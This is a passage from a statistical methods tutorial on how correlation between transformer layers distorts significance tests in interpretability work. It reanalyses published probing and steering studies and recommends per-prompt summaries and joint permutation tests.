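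Replacing the sign test with a test that uses the size of the differences does not help. Toothaker, Banz and colleagues (1983), in *N = 1 Designs*, report calculations by Gastwirth and Rubin for series in which successive observations have a correlation of 0.4. At a nominal 5% level, the one-sample t-test and the Wilcoxon test each rejected a true null hypothesis 14% of the time, and the sign test did so 11% of the time.

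The variance formula reproduces these figures for a long series if layers $d$ apart have correlation $0.4^d$. The variance of the average is then 2.33 times what it would be if the layers were independent, so a one-sided threshold set at 1.645 standard errors under independence is only 1.08 true standard errors, and the average exceeds it by chance 14% of the time. For the count of positive signs, the variance ratio is 1.86, and the same calculation gives 11%.

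A t-test over layers has a further problem, because it estimates its standard error from how much the layers differ from each other. Positive correlation makes layers resemble each other, so the estimated standard error shrinks while the true one grows. If all pairs are correlated at $\rho$, the t statistic is too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (L-1)\rho}{1-\rho}},$$

which is $\sqrt{33} \approx 5.7$ for 32 layers and $\rho = 0.5$. A two-sided t-test at the 5% level would then find a difference more than 70% of the time when there is none.

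The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Like the sign test, it calculates its p-value by treating every combination of signs as equally likely. If all 32 differences favour A, both tests give a one-sided p-value of $2^{-32}$, but this result occurs once in 33 trials when every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5.

Some analysts instead compute a p-value at each layer and combine them. Fisher's method adds $-2\ln p_\ell$ over the layers and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a normal score, adds the scores and divides by $\sqrt{L}$. Both methods assume the p-values are independent. If 32 identical layers each have $p = 0.2$, the combined p-value should be 0.2, but Fisher's method gives 0.0015 and Stouffer's gives about 0.000001.

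Counting the layers that are individually significant also overstates significance when layers are correlated. If 32 layers were independent, 8 or more would reach the 5% level by chance with probability 0.00014, but if they were identical, all 32 would reach it together 5% of the time.

Genetics has long had the same problem because neighbouring positions on a chromosome tend to vary together. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, note that the binomial count, Fisher's method and Stouffer's method can err in either direction under dependence but usually reject too often. Negative correlations would reduce the variance of a count and make the test too strict, but there is little reason to expect them when layers share examples and a residual stream. In simulations, Alves and Yu (2014), in *Accuracy Evaluation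 of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values*, found that methods that assume independence can give inaccurate combined p-values even when correlations are weak. Methods that use the correlations did much better. Brown's version of Fisher's method, for example, includes the covariances in the variance of the total and adjusts the chi-squared distribution to match.

Tests that count only genuine repetitions usually give larger p-values. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) trains small 8-layer models with three random seeds and notes that a sign test over three seeds can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.125. Counting every layer in every seed would give 24 signs and a minimum p-value of $6 \times 10^{-8}$, without training another model. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) treats each seed as one observation in its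 main tests, and either averages an effect over layers or tests it separately in five bands of depth.

### Looking for an effect at any layer

The same correlations make the standard analysis too cautious when a researcher tests all 32 layers and claims only that at least one shows the effect. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below $0.05/32 \approx 0.0016$ in at least one layer. If the layers are independent and there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive is 4.9%, close to the intended 5%. Correlated layers provide fewer separate opportunities for a false positive, so the rate is lower. For one-sided tests on jointly normal scores, it falls to about 3.1% if every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 0.8% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. If the layers are identical, it is 0.16%.

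As Cinar and Viechtbauer stress, Bonferroni requires no assumption about dependence, so its false-alarm rate never exceeds the nominal one. But it can miss real effects. With 32 nearly identical layers, which need hardly any correction, a layer with $p = 0.004$ still fails the corrected threshold. Correcting for an effective number of tests instead can recover some of this lost power.

An analyst can't tell from the correlations between layers alone whether a published p-value is too low or too high. The evidence is probably overstated if a paper reports an effect "at most layers", but probably understated if it reports one "at layer 17, after Bonferroni correction".

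### Correlations with one point per layer

Papers also report correlations in which each layer is a data point. They may correlate a probe's AUC with layer number to show that information builds up with depth, or correlate two measurements across layers to show that one predicts the other. The usual p-value assumes that the 32 points are independent.

Two unrelated profiles can easily look related if both are smooth. To see how easily, put each profile on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and call the values $x_\ell$ and $y_\ell$. Their correlation is then the average of the products $x_\ell y_\ell$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the lag-1 autocorrelations, the correlations between a profile's values at adjacent layers, and suppose the autocorrelations fade as $r_1^d$ and $r_2^d$ with distance $d$. If the profiles are unrelated, products $d$ layers apart have a correlation of $(r_1 r_2)^d$. Over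 a long profile, the variance of their average exceeds the independent value by a factor of

$$1 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} (r_1 r_2)^d = \frac{1 + r_1 r_2}{1 - r_1 r_2},$$

so that the $n$ layers are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2}$$

independent points. The idea goes back to work by Bartlett in 1935, according to *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024).

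If two layer profiles each have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, 32 layers carry about as much information about their correlation as 3.4 independent points. The correlation between two unrelated profiles then has a standard deviation of roughly 0.55 instead of 0.18, so a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance. The two autocorrelations matter only through their product, $r_1 r_2$. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) points out that the ordinary test is fine if either series is serially independent.

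Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, applies this formula to conversations between people and chatbots, where each turn depends on earlier ones. In one example, a correlation of 0.15 over 200 turns has a p-value of 0.034 by the usual test. If the two series have autocorrelations of 0.8 and 0.33, the 200 turns are equivalent to about 117 independent ones, and the p-value rises to 0.11. In Schessl's simulations, the usual test's false positive rate stayed near its nominal level when one series was not autocorrelated, but rose as high as 71% when both were.

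In Schessl's 202 real conversations, running totals had an average lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.91, while measures of how far the text's meaning moved from one turn to the next averaged 0.17. The residual stream is also a running total, so measurements of it are likely to be much smoother across layers than measurements of what each layer adds. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports smooth profiles over the top 40 to 60% of depth. The scores of the three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model tested, and by 0.0006 in Mistral 7B.

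### Profiles with a trend

The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ assumes that both series are stationary, meaning that each has a constant mean and the correlation between two of its points depends only on the distance between them. Many layer profiles are not stationary. Probe accuracy often rises through the first half of a model and then flattens, and layer number increases by one at every layer.

The usual estimate of the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.91 for the numbers 1 to 32 and 0.95 for 1 to 64. The formula therefore gives 3.1 effective points for two straight lines of either length. These figures don't measure the strength of the evidence, because a straight line is not a random series that rose by chance. Any two profiles that rise steadily will correlate strongly, whatever caused each to rise.

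In the previous section's simple model, each layer adds an unrelated update to the residual stream, so the stream's component along any fixed direction is a random walk, changing by an independent random step at each layer. The correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however many layers there are, so large correlations can easily arise by chance. A random walk's correlation with layer number is also 0.76 or more in absolute value in more than a third of cases.

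More elaborate versions of the formula use the autocorrelation at every distance, but 32 layers are too few to estimate these autocorrelations well. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* notes that the estimated variance can even be negative. The recommended fix is to set the variance to $1/n$, its value for a series with no autocorrelation.

### Citation errors and depth

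*Where Fake Citations Are Made* tests whether errors in a model's references can be detected from its activations. The researchers had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, write references on 50 computer science topics. They trained separate probes at each layer to detect errors in the title, authors, year, venue and DOI. For authors, the AUC rises from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46. For the year, it falls from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 by layer 62.

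To show that AUC changes differently across layers for different fields, the paper computes Spearman correlations between layer number and AUC, using ranks instead of raw values.

| Field | Correlation with layer number | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | +0.763 | 3.87×10⁻⁷ |
| Authors | +0.600 | 0.00028 |
| Title | +0.554 | 0.0010 |
| Venue | +0.371 | 0.037 |
| Year | −0.516 | 0.0025 |

These p-values match the standard formula for 32 independent points. The layer-by-layer results include only even-numbered layers, so the test probably used every second layer. Skipping layers reduces the dependence a little, but layers two apart still share nearly all of their residual stream, and every layer uses the same references.

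The DOI field has the smallest p-value, even though its AUC, according to the paper, fluctuates narrowly around 0.878. A rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so a tiny but steady drift can produce a stronger correlation than the much larger rise for the authors field. If AUC could drift smoothly across layers without any underlying trend, a correlation of 0.76 would not be unusual.

The paper's other tests on the profiles have the same problem. It compares pairs of fields with Fisher's z-test, which transforms each correlation so that its variance depends only on the number of points. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) show in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that, for brain imaging data, this transformation no longer stabilizes the variance when the series are autocorrelated. The z-test also treats the two fields as separate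 samples, although they come from the same references.

A permutation test checks whether all five fields share one relationship between layer and AUC. Its statistic is the variance of the five correlations, 0.205, which is larger than in any of 10,000 shuffles. But each shuffle reassigns field labels across individual pairs of layer and AUC, which replaces each field's smooth profile with noise. The correlations in the shuffled data are therefore close to zero, with a variance of about 0.03. For five unrelated random walks, the correlations with layer would have an average variance of about 0.35, higher than the observed 0.205.

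The paper also reports a 95% interval for the layer where each field's AUC peaks. Four of the five intervals are narrow, such as layers 44 to 46 for authors, but the interval for venue runs from layer 4 to layer 48. The paper obtains these intervals by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the AUC values. Their width therefore depends on the noise level the researchers chose, and it doesn't show whether the peak would move if other references were used.

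The measured profiles clearly rise for authors and fall for the year, but whether these trends would persist with other topics still needs testing. The data are well suited to such a test because the researchers already assign each topic wholly to training or testing. A reanalysis would resample whole topics, refit the probes for all fields and layers, and recompute the five correlations each time. Researchers could then answer the paper's question directly from the range of the difference between, say, the correlations for authors and the year. An 80/20 split leaves only ten topics for testing, so it would help to rotate the split until every topic has served as a test topic.

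Correlation between layers makes a count of layers overstate significance, but it can make a comparison between two layers more precise, because errors that the layers share cancel when we subtract one AUC from the other. Suppose the AUC for authors has a standard error of 0.02 at both layer 8 and layer 46, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.95. The standard error of the difference is then $0.02 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.006$, compared with a measured rise of 0.043. The result could well be stronger than a sceptic expects. A claim about language models in general would still need layer profiles from other models, because these profiles come from only one.

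### Predicting where steering works

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looks for a way to choose a steering layer that takes little computation. The method uses the logit lens, which feeds the residual stream from a middle layer directly into the model's output stage. $A_{\text{lin}}$ is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token. Billa compares it with $\Delta P$, the increase in a target token's probability when a steering vector is added at that layer.

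The layer-by-layer comparison covers five families of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation between $A_{\text{lin}}$ and $\Delta P$ ranges from 0.72 to 0.87 within families and is 0.777 across all 130 layer-family pairs.

Billa recognizes that both quantities rise with depth, and uses a permutation test and a partial correlation to check whether this explains the result. The permutation test shuffles the $\Delta P$ values among the layers of each family, and none of 10,000 shuffles gives a correlation as high as 0.777. Billa states that this test does not preserve autocorrelation, but argues that the partial correlation directly addresses this. The partial correlation removes the part of each quantity that changes linearly with layer number and correlates what remains, giving 0.507 with a p-value below $10^{-9}$.

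That p-value is again calculated as if the 130 points were independent, so the argument works only if removing a straight line also removes the autocorrelation. Billa's published values for arithmetic allow a check. $A_{\text{lin}}$ is zero through layer 19, 0.004 at layer 20, and then 0.264, 0.545, 0.686, 0.643 and 0.573 over the next five layers. A straight line fits these values badly. The residuals start positive, fall steadily to −0.25 at layer 20, jump to 0.37 by layer 23, and still have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.84.

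If the residuals of $\Delta P$ are equally smooth, the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ gives about 4.5 points per family instead of 26. Assuming the five families are independent of each other, they would provide about 22 points in total, and a partial correlation of 0.507 would have a p-value of about 0.02. This p-value is rough because the residuals are not stationary and all five families come from the same model. There may well be a relationship, but the evidence for it is far weaker than a p-value of $10^{-9}$ would indicate.

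Unrelated quantities can also correlate across layers because their profiles have similar shapes, and no effective sample size can fix this. Suppose that in a 26-layer model, with layers numbered from 0, one quantity switches from 0 to 1 at layer 20 and an unrelated one does so at layer 22. Their partial correlation, controlling for layer number, is 0.60, with a nominal p-value of about 0.001. Any two measurements that switch on late will pass this check. In the arithmetic family, the model's sensitivity to small random perturbations has a rank correlation of −0.990 with steering success, stronger than the 0.719 for $A_{\text{lin}}$. That sensitivity falls at every step from layer 18 to layer 24.

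Billa also looks at only the pairs where $A_{\text{lin}}$ is above zero, and reports that $A_{\text{lin}}$ still correlates positively with $\Delta P$ there, while layer number alone does not separate good layers from bad ones. This addresses the problem better, although the paper gives no figure for the correlation. However, in the paper's comparison of layer-selection rules, always steering at layer 24 achieves at least 92% of the best possible effect in four families and 79% in geography, so depth alone is a good guide in this model.

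A reanalysis could keep each profile whole and test whether it matches the right family. If $A_{\text{lin}}$ carries information beyond the general tendency to switch on late, the arithmetic profile should predict steering better for arithmetic than for geography. There are 120 ways to pair five $A_{\text{lin}}$ profiles with five $\Delta P$ profiles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. The reanalysis should also allow for the choice of prompts, because the same few prompts affect the result at all 26 layers. Billa computes the steering vector for analogies from only three prompts with the target answer, and the one for word transformations from four.

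The paper's main result does not depend on counting layers, because each family of prompts contributes one point. For 24 other families, each with two possible answers, Billa takes the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the largest $\Delta P$ over all layers. The rank correlation between these two values is 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from families where both values are close to zero. Among families with a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation is about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B (12 families) and Pythia-2.8B (9 families), and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. These 24 families would also suit the matching test much better than the original five, because their profiles can be paired in far more ways.

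## Choosing the claim and the unit of observation

Analysts first have to decide what claim a layer profile should support. They can then rearrange most profiles so that the test doesn't depend on the number of layers, as Billa does by using one point per family of prompts.

If a sweep covers all 32 layers of a model and method A leads at 24 of them on a given test set, that count has no sampling error from the choice of layers. It is still uncertain whether A would lead on other examples, after retraining, or in another model. Each of these questions has its own unit of observation.

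### Claims and units

| Claim | What to repeat | Summary for each unit |
|---|---|---|
| An effect at layer 20, named in advance | Examples | Effect at layer 20 |
| An effect at some layer | Examples | The whole profile; the test uses the largest average effect and allows for the search |
| A positive effect on average over layers | Examples | Mean over layers |
| A positive effect at most layers | Examples | Share of layers with a positive effect |
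| A trend with depth | Examples | Slope of the effect against layer number |
| An effect that survives retraining | Seeds | Any of these summaries, averaged over examples |
| An effect that holds for other concepts | Concepts | The same, for each concept |
| An effect that holds across models | Models | The same, averaged within each model |

The examples in an experiment might be test statements for a probe or prompts for a steering vector. When they come in groups, such as paraphrases of one question, the group is the unit of observation. A seed can control the sampling of text, the initial weights of a probe or the training of the whole model, and repeating the experiment with different seeds supports a claim only about the step the seed controls. Ten thousand prompts run on one model count as one observation for a claim about models in general.

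A can win at most layers on a typical prompt even if fewer than half the layers have a real effect. Suppose A wins on every prompt at 10 of 32 layers, and each prompt is a coin flip at the other 22. On the average prompt, A then wins at $(10 + 11)/32 \approx 66\%$ of layers. With enough prompts, a test will show that this share is above half, even though only 10 layers have an effect.

To show an effect at a majority of layers, an analyst can compute a p-value over prompts at each layer, take the 17th smallest of the 32, and multiply it by 16. If fewer than 17 layers had an effect, at least 16 would have none, and the 17th smallest p-value could not be lower than the smallest p-value among those 16. Multiplying by 16 is a Bonferroni correction for those 16 layers, and it is valid however the layers depend on each other. For significance at the 0.05 level, the 17th smallest p-value has to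 be below about 0.003. A claim about every layer requires all 32 p-values to be below 0.05, with no further correction.

### One number per prompt

The simplest repair is to reduce each unit's layer profile to one number and run an ordinary test over units. Let $d_{i\ell}$ be the difference between methods A and B on prompt $i$ at layer $\ell$. The summary for prompt $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell\, d_{i\ell},$$

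with weights $c_\ell$ that the analyst fixes before seeing the results. Weights of $1/L$ give the mean. A weight of 1 at layer 20 and 0 elsewhere gives the effect at that layer. For the slope, the weights are

$$c_\ell = \frac{\ell - \bar\ell}{\sum_k (k - \bar\ell)^2},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average layer number. The share of positive layers isn't a weighted sum, but the analyst can use it in the same way.

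The variance of $s_i$ depends on the covariance between every pair of layers:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_i) = \sum_{\ell,m} c_\ell c_m\,\mathrm{Cov}(d_{i\ell}, d_{im}).$$

The analyst doesn't have to estimate these covariances, because they already affect how much $s_i$ varies from prompt to prompt, and the test measures that variation directly. Testing over prompts also works for trends. A smooth profile can easily slope upwards by chance, but if the slopes of separate prompts are negative as often as positive, the test won't detect a trend.

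Suppose a researcher compares two methods, A and B, for computing a steering vector on 20 prompts at each of 32 layers. The score is the increase in the probability of a target word, in percentage points. Over all 640 combinations of prompt and layer, A leads by 1.2 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4.0. A has the higher average score at 28 of the 32 layers and on 13 of the 20 prompts. The average differences for the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 3.0.

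| Observations | Test | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 640 combinations | t-test, standard error $4.0/\sqrt{640} = 0.16$ | about $10^{-13}$ |
| 32 layers | Sign test, 28 positive | 0.00002 |
| 20 prompts | t-test, standard error $3.0/\sqrt{20} = 0.67$ | 0.09 |
| 20 prompts | Sign test, 13 positive | 0.26 |

The estimated effect is 1.2 points in both t-tests, but only the tests over prompts account for the uncertainty from sampling prompts. A leads at nearly every layer because a few prompts strongly favour A at most layers, and a new set of prompts might not include any like them.

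Averaging over 32 layers lowers the standard error a little, from about 0.9 at a single layer named in advance to 0.67. With 64 layers and the same correlations, it would be almost the same. Doubling the number of prompts to 40, with the same mean and spread, would reduce the standard error to 0.47 and the p-value to about 0.016.

The summary has to match the claim. If A is worse in early layers and better in late ones, the mean can be zero even though both effects are real. A few layers with huge effects can produce a high mean. This is a common risk with steering, because some layers respond much more strongly than others. The multiple-testing problem returns if researchers try the mean, the slope and several bands of layers and report whichever is significant, or if they choose the best layer from the same data.

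AUC requires examples from both classes, so it can't be computed for a single example. A researcher can instead score each example as right or wrong, or compute an AUC for each topic if the topics are large enough. A researcher can also resample the examples, as in the bootstrap described earlier, and recompute the single summary of the profile each time.

### Tokens, responses and prompts

Bogdan, a neuroscientist who works on interpretability, says researchers can often bend the assumptions of statistical tests, except for independence. Interpretability data usually have several levels. A response contains many tokens, a prompt can have many responses, and a task category contains many prompts. Bogdan considers an unexpectedly tiny p-value a strong sign that the analysis has ignored one of these levels.

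Bogdan had a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answer 50 multiple-choice questions and took the layer 10 residual stream at every token, which gave more than 10,000 vectors. Bogdan then trained a classifier to identify which of the 50 responses each vector came from, splitting the tokens at random so that the training and test sets both contained tokens from every response. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Bogdan found this accuracy suspiciously high, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

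Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents its own uncertainty, and trains a probe on single tokens to predict whether the final answer will be correct. All tokens in a response have the same label. If tokens from one response appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by using features that identify the response, without detecting any uncertainty. Assigning each response entirely to the training set or the test set prevents this. In one project, Bogdan kept only one token from each response.

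The demonstration is about tokens, but the same thing would happen if someone pooled activations from several layers and split them at random, because one example's activations from layers 20 and 21 could end up on opposite sides of the split.

Bogdan's own work on reasoning models includes an example of using one number per unit. For each of 20 responses, the researchers wanted to know whether two matrices agreed. Each matrix described how sentences influence each other and had 1,000 to 40,000 entries. Pooling the entries would have given more than 100,000 points and a tiny p-value. Instead, they computed one correlation per response and reported the average, noting that 18 of the 20 were positive. A sign test on that count gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0004, which is still strong evidence. Bogdan notes that a multilevel regression, which models the variation at each level, would be more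 correct but harder for most readers to follow.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also computes its statistics cluster by cluster. Treating the rows of one of its measurements as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tests whether models that represent "valid" and "plausible" in similar directions also make more mistakes about valid but implausible arguments. For each combination of model and prompt, the paper averages the similarity of the two directions over the layers where steering works well, so layers don't count as separate observations. A multilevel regression on 57 such combinations from ten models gives each model its own baseline. Similarity predicts the size of this bias (p = 0.017).

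This p-value comes from a normal distribution, which tends to make it too small with only ten models. If similarity varies mainly between models, a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom is more appropriate and gives about 0.04. If the researchers chose the layers using the same data on which they judged steering, the result also depends on how they made that choice.

### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

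*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares two rules for choosing where to remove a concept, such as sentiment or negation, from a model. One rule removes the concept's direction at the layers where it best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The other removes it at slightly later "handoff" layers, where the direction has largely stopped changing. The better rule is the one that leaves less separation at the final layer.

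The handoff layers won in 341 of 493 trials, or 69%. If the trials were independent coin flips, the probability of at least 341 wins would be about $5 \times 10^{-18}$. But the trials cover 17 concepts in each of 29 models, and results within a model are strongly related. The handoff layers won for all 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models, and for only one of 17 in GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium. If the trials were independent with a 69% success rate, it would be unusual for even one of the 29 models to have 17 wins.

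Henry therefore computes the share of concepts won in each model and applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 29 shares, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00134. An earlier version of the study with 16 models had a p-value of 0.15 on the same test, although its 272 trials would have seemed like a large sample.

Models may not be independent either. The 29 models belong to eight families, including eight Pythia models and five OPT models, and models in a family usually share an architecture and much of their training data. By the published win rates, the handoff layers are ahead in six of the eight families, though only narrowly in GPT-2 (36 wins out of 68). A one-sided sign test over families gives a p-value of 0.14. A test with only eight units has little power, so this result isn't evidence against the effect, but we should be less confident that the effect holds in a new family than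 we would be from the p-value of 0.00134 alone.

A comparison tested at the right level can still have other problems. Handoff layers are never earlier than the layers they are compared with, and removing a direction later gives the model less opportunity to rebuild it. Henry ran a control that removes the direction at the same number of other layers at similar depths. The handoff layers did better in 263 of 493 trials, with a model-level p-value of 0.456. The original advantage seems to come from removing the direction later, so the p-value of 0.00134 does not support the handoff rule itself.

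Another control compares the handoff layers with randomly placed ones in 13 models. Henry reports that the handoff layers won 169 of 221 comparisons and notes that there is no model-level test, but the paper gives enough information for a simple one. The handoff layers won for most concepts in 10 of the 13 models, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.046. Without Gemma-2-2b, whose directions Henry considers too unstable to interpret, the count is 9 of 12 and the p-value is 0.07.

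Results for single models can also change when someone repeats the measurement. The win rate in Pythia-160m fell from 59% to 29% between versions of the study that used the same number of text pairs, and Henry could not determine why. An earlier version also found an apparent difference between two types of attention (p = 0.022), which disappeared after the study added models and remeasured the old ones.

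### A hundred lists of animals

*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* examines what happens inside a model that is naming as many animals as it can, just before it switches from one category, such as farm animals, to another. Each model writes 100 lists with different random seeds. Each list contributes one observation to a test, however many animals it contains.

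One hypothesis is that a model switches categories when the current one runs out of active candidates. The Jacobian lens translates the activations at a layer into words, and the researchers count how many of the 25 most active words are animals from the current category that the model hasn't named yet. For each list, they correlate this count with whether the model switches next. They test across lists whether this correlation is stronger than the correlation between switching and the total number of animals left in the category.

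The paper divides each model's depth into five bins of about equal size and runs this test in each bin. It applies a Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In Gemma-2-9B, the active candidates predict switching better in every bin but the deepest. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they do so only in the deepest bin, and in Qwen2.5-7B they don't do so in any bin. A single average over depth would have hidden these differences. Testing five bins also loses less statistical power to the correction than testing every layer separately would.

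The steering experiments are an exception to the rule of one observation per seed. The paper pools all decisions to switch or stay and applies Fisher's exact test, which assumes the decisions are independent. A list from Gemma-2-9B has 36 animals on average, so 100 lists contain about 3,500 decisions. The researchers could instead compute each list's switch rate and treat each list as one observation. The largest effects would almost certainly remain significant, since steering at layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B raises the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70.

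All 100 seeds use the same prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, one of the effects averaged over layers has a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-111}$, which leaves little doubt that the effect exists when this model lists animals in response to this prompt. Finding out whether it extends to fruits or countries would require repeating the experiment across subjects. The replication in several models is better evidence of generality than any single p-value.

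### Reporting agreement without a p-value

Agreement across layers is evidence that a result does not depend on the choice of layer. If A beats B only at layer 20, a reader may suspect that the researcher searched for a favourable layer, but this is much less of a worry if A also wins at 27 other layers. A researcher can report the number of layers at which A wins without giving a p-value.

*The Reference Matters* does this for the win rates mentioned earlier. Its "layers" are weight matrices from the middle 70% of the network's depth. Alongside the win rate, the paper gives each method's median and lowest accuracy over these layers. In the network where the new method loses at some layers, its median accuracy is 86.3%, against 78.6% for the older method, and its lowest is 67.2%, against 64.1%. For a separate comparison on image-generation models, the paper does report p-values, computed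 over five matched seeds.

*The Reference Matters* also found that the benchmark numbers its layers alphabetically by name, so block 10 comes directly after block 1. A band of consecutively numbered layers may therefore not be continuous in the network. An earlier study had compared methods over one such broken band, layers 20 to 73. *The Reference Matters* restored the network's own layer order before choosing the middle 70%.

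A good description also includes where the exceptions are and how large the differences are. Eight losses scattered through the network suggest that the methods are close, but losses in the first eight layers suggest that A needs information the model has not yet computed. To show uncertainty as well, the researcher can resample the prompts to get a range for the count.

Agreement across layers cannot rule out an error that affects all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on each trained model with probes on 100 copies of that model with random weights. In one task, probes on the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. Counting the layers that beat random guessing would have shown a positive result at all of them, even though the probes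 may not have relied on anything the model learned in training. In a second task, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. In a third, which looked for a map of the world in Pythia-160M, probes on the final layers clearly did better.

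## Permutation tests that keep dependent layers together

Reducing each prompt's layer profile to one number works for a mean, a slope or a share of layers. A permutation test can also handle statistics that exist only for a whole set of examples, such as the best AUC at any layer or the number of consecutive layers above a threshold. The analyst randomly rearranges something whose order wouldn't matter if the null hypothesis were true, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance.

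### One shuffle for every layer

Suppose a researcher has saved activations from 32 layers for 400 statements, half of them true, and has trained a truth probe at each layer. A joint permutation test goes as follows:

1. Fit and score the probes with the real labels, and compute one statistic, $T_{\text{obs}}$, from the layer profile.
2. Shuffle the 400 labels over the statements once.
3. Using these shuffled labels at every layer, refit and rescore all the probes, and compute the same statistic, $T_b$.
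4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Compute the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the formula is valid for any number of shuffles $B$, and even 20 can give a p-value just below 0.05. More shuffles make the possible p-values more closely spaced and give the test more power.

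To compare two probing methods, A and B, the researcher should swap their results within each example with probability 1/2, using the same swap at every layer. If $d_{i\ell}$ is the difference between A and B on example $i$ at layer $\ell$, a swap flips the sign of all 32 differences for that example. Shuffling labels is the wrong test here because it reduces both methods to chance, whereas the null hypothesis is only that they do equally well. The probes don't need refitting, but the conclusion then applies only to these particular probes. If the metric is AUC, which compares scores between examples, the two methods' scores must also be on a common scale, such as ranks, before they are swapped.

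*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses sign flips to compare two layers of one model. The researchers measured how well each of 12 layers predicts activity in 416 brain regions of people listening to a story. For each pair of layers and each region, they randomly flipped the sign of the difference between the two layers' scores for each participant, which is the same as swapping the layers' labels for that person. Most pairs of layers did not differ in most regions.

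### Why separate shuffles fail

Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged. If layers 20 and 21 arrange the statements in nearly the same way, shuffled labels that a probe at layer 20 happens to fit well will also be fit well by a probe at layer 21. Scores at similar layers therefore rise and fall together in the shuffled profiles, much as they do by chance in real profiles.

If the analyst shuffles the labels separately at each layer, a lucky labelling at layer 20 has no effect on layer 21. The shuffled profiles then behave like 32 independent layers, and the test reproduces the p-value it was meant to correct. The table compares the two procedures when every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, assuming normal scores and a large number of shuffles. The mean and maximum are in units of one layer's standard error.

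| Statistic over 32 layers | Observed value | p-value, same shuffle at every layer | p-value, separate shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive layers | 24 | 0.27 | 0.0035 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.08 | 8×10⁻⁹ |
| Maximum | 2.8 | 0.046 | 0.079 |

Separate shuffles greatly overstate the evidence from the count and the mean, and understate the evidence from the maximum.

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the problem in Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Boltz-1 has a stack of 48 blocks similar to transformer layers. They trained a probe at each block to detect which parts of a protein line a binding pocket. To see what results chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times and used each shuffle at all 48 blocks.

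A natural way to decide when information first appears is to look for three blocks in a row where the probe's score exceeds a threshold that shuffled data exceed 5% of the time. Shuffled data passed this rule somewhere in the stack 12 to 17% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.5% expected if the blocks were independent. Requiring five blocks in a row reduced the rate to between 4 and 7%.

The researchers had chosen the five-block rule beforehand, using simulated data in which noise at neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9. In one simulation, a weak signal began at stage 20 of 65, but the three-block rule placed its start at stage 1. On the real proteins, the probes exceeded the threshold at all 48 blocks, so both rules give the same answer. The safe number of consecutive blocks depends on the network and the data. A researcher could also use the length of the longest run as the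 statistic in a joint permutation test, which would give a p-value without such a rule.

### The largest effect at any layer

A researcher who reports the best layer has searched all of them, so the p-value should account for the search. In a joint permutation test, the researcher records the largest result across all layers in each shuffle, then sets the threshold $c$ so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it. Any layer whose real result exceeds $c$ is significant.

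This controls the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the layers. If no layer has an effect, a false positive occurs only when the largest of the 32 results exceeds $c$, which happens 5% of the time. If some layers do have effects, only the others can produce false positives. In any shuffle, the largest result among those other layers is at most the largest over all layers, so it exceeds $c$ in at most 5% of shuffles. Shuffling labels still reproduces chance variation at these layers, so the probability of a false positive is also at most 5%.

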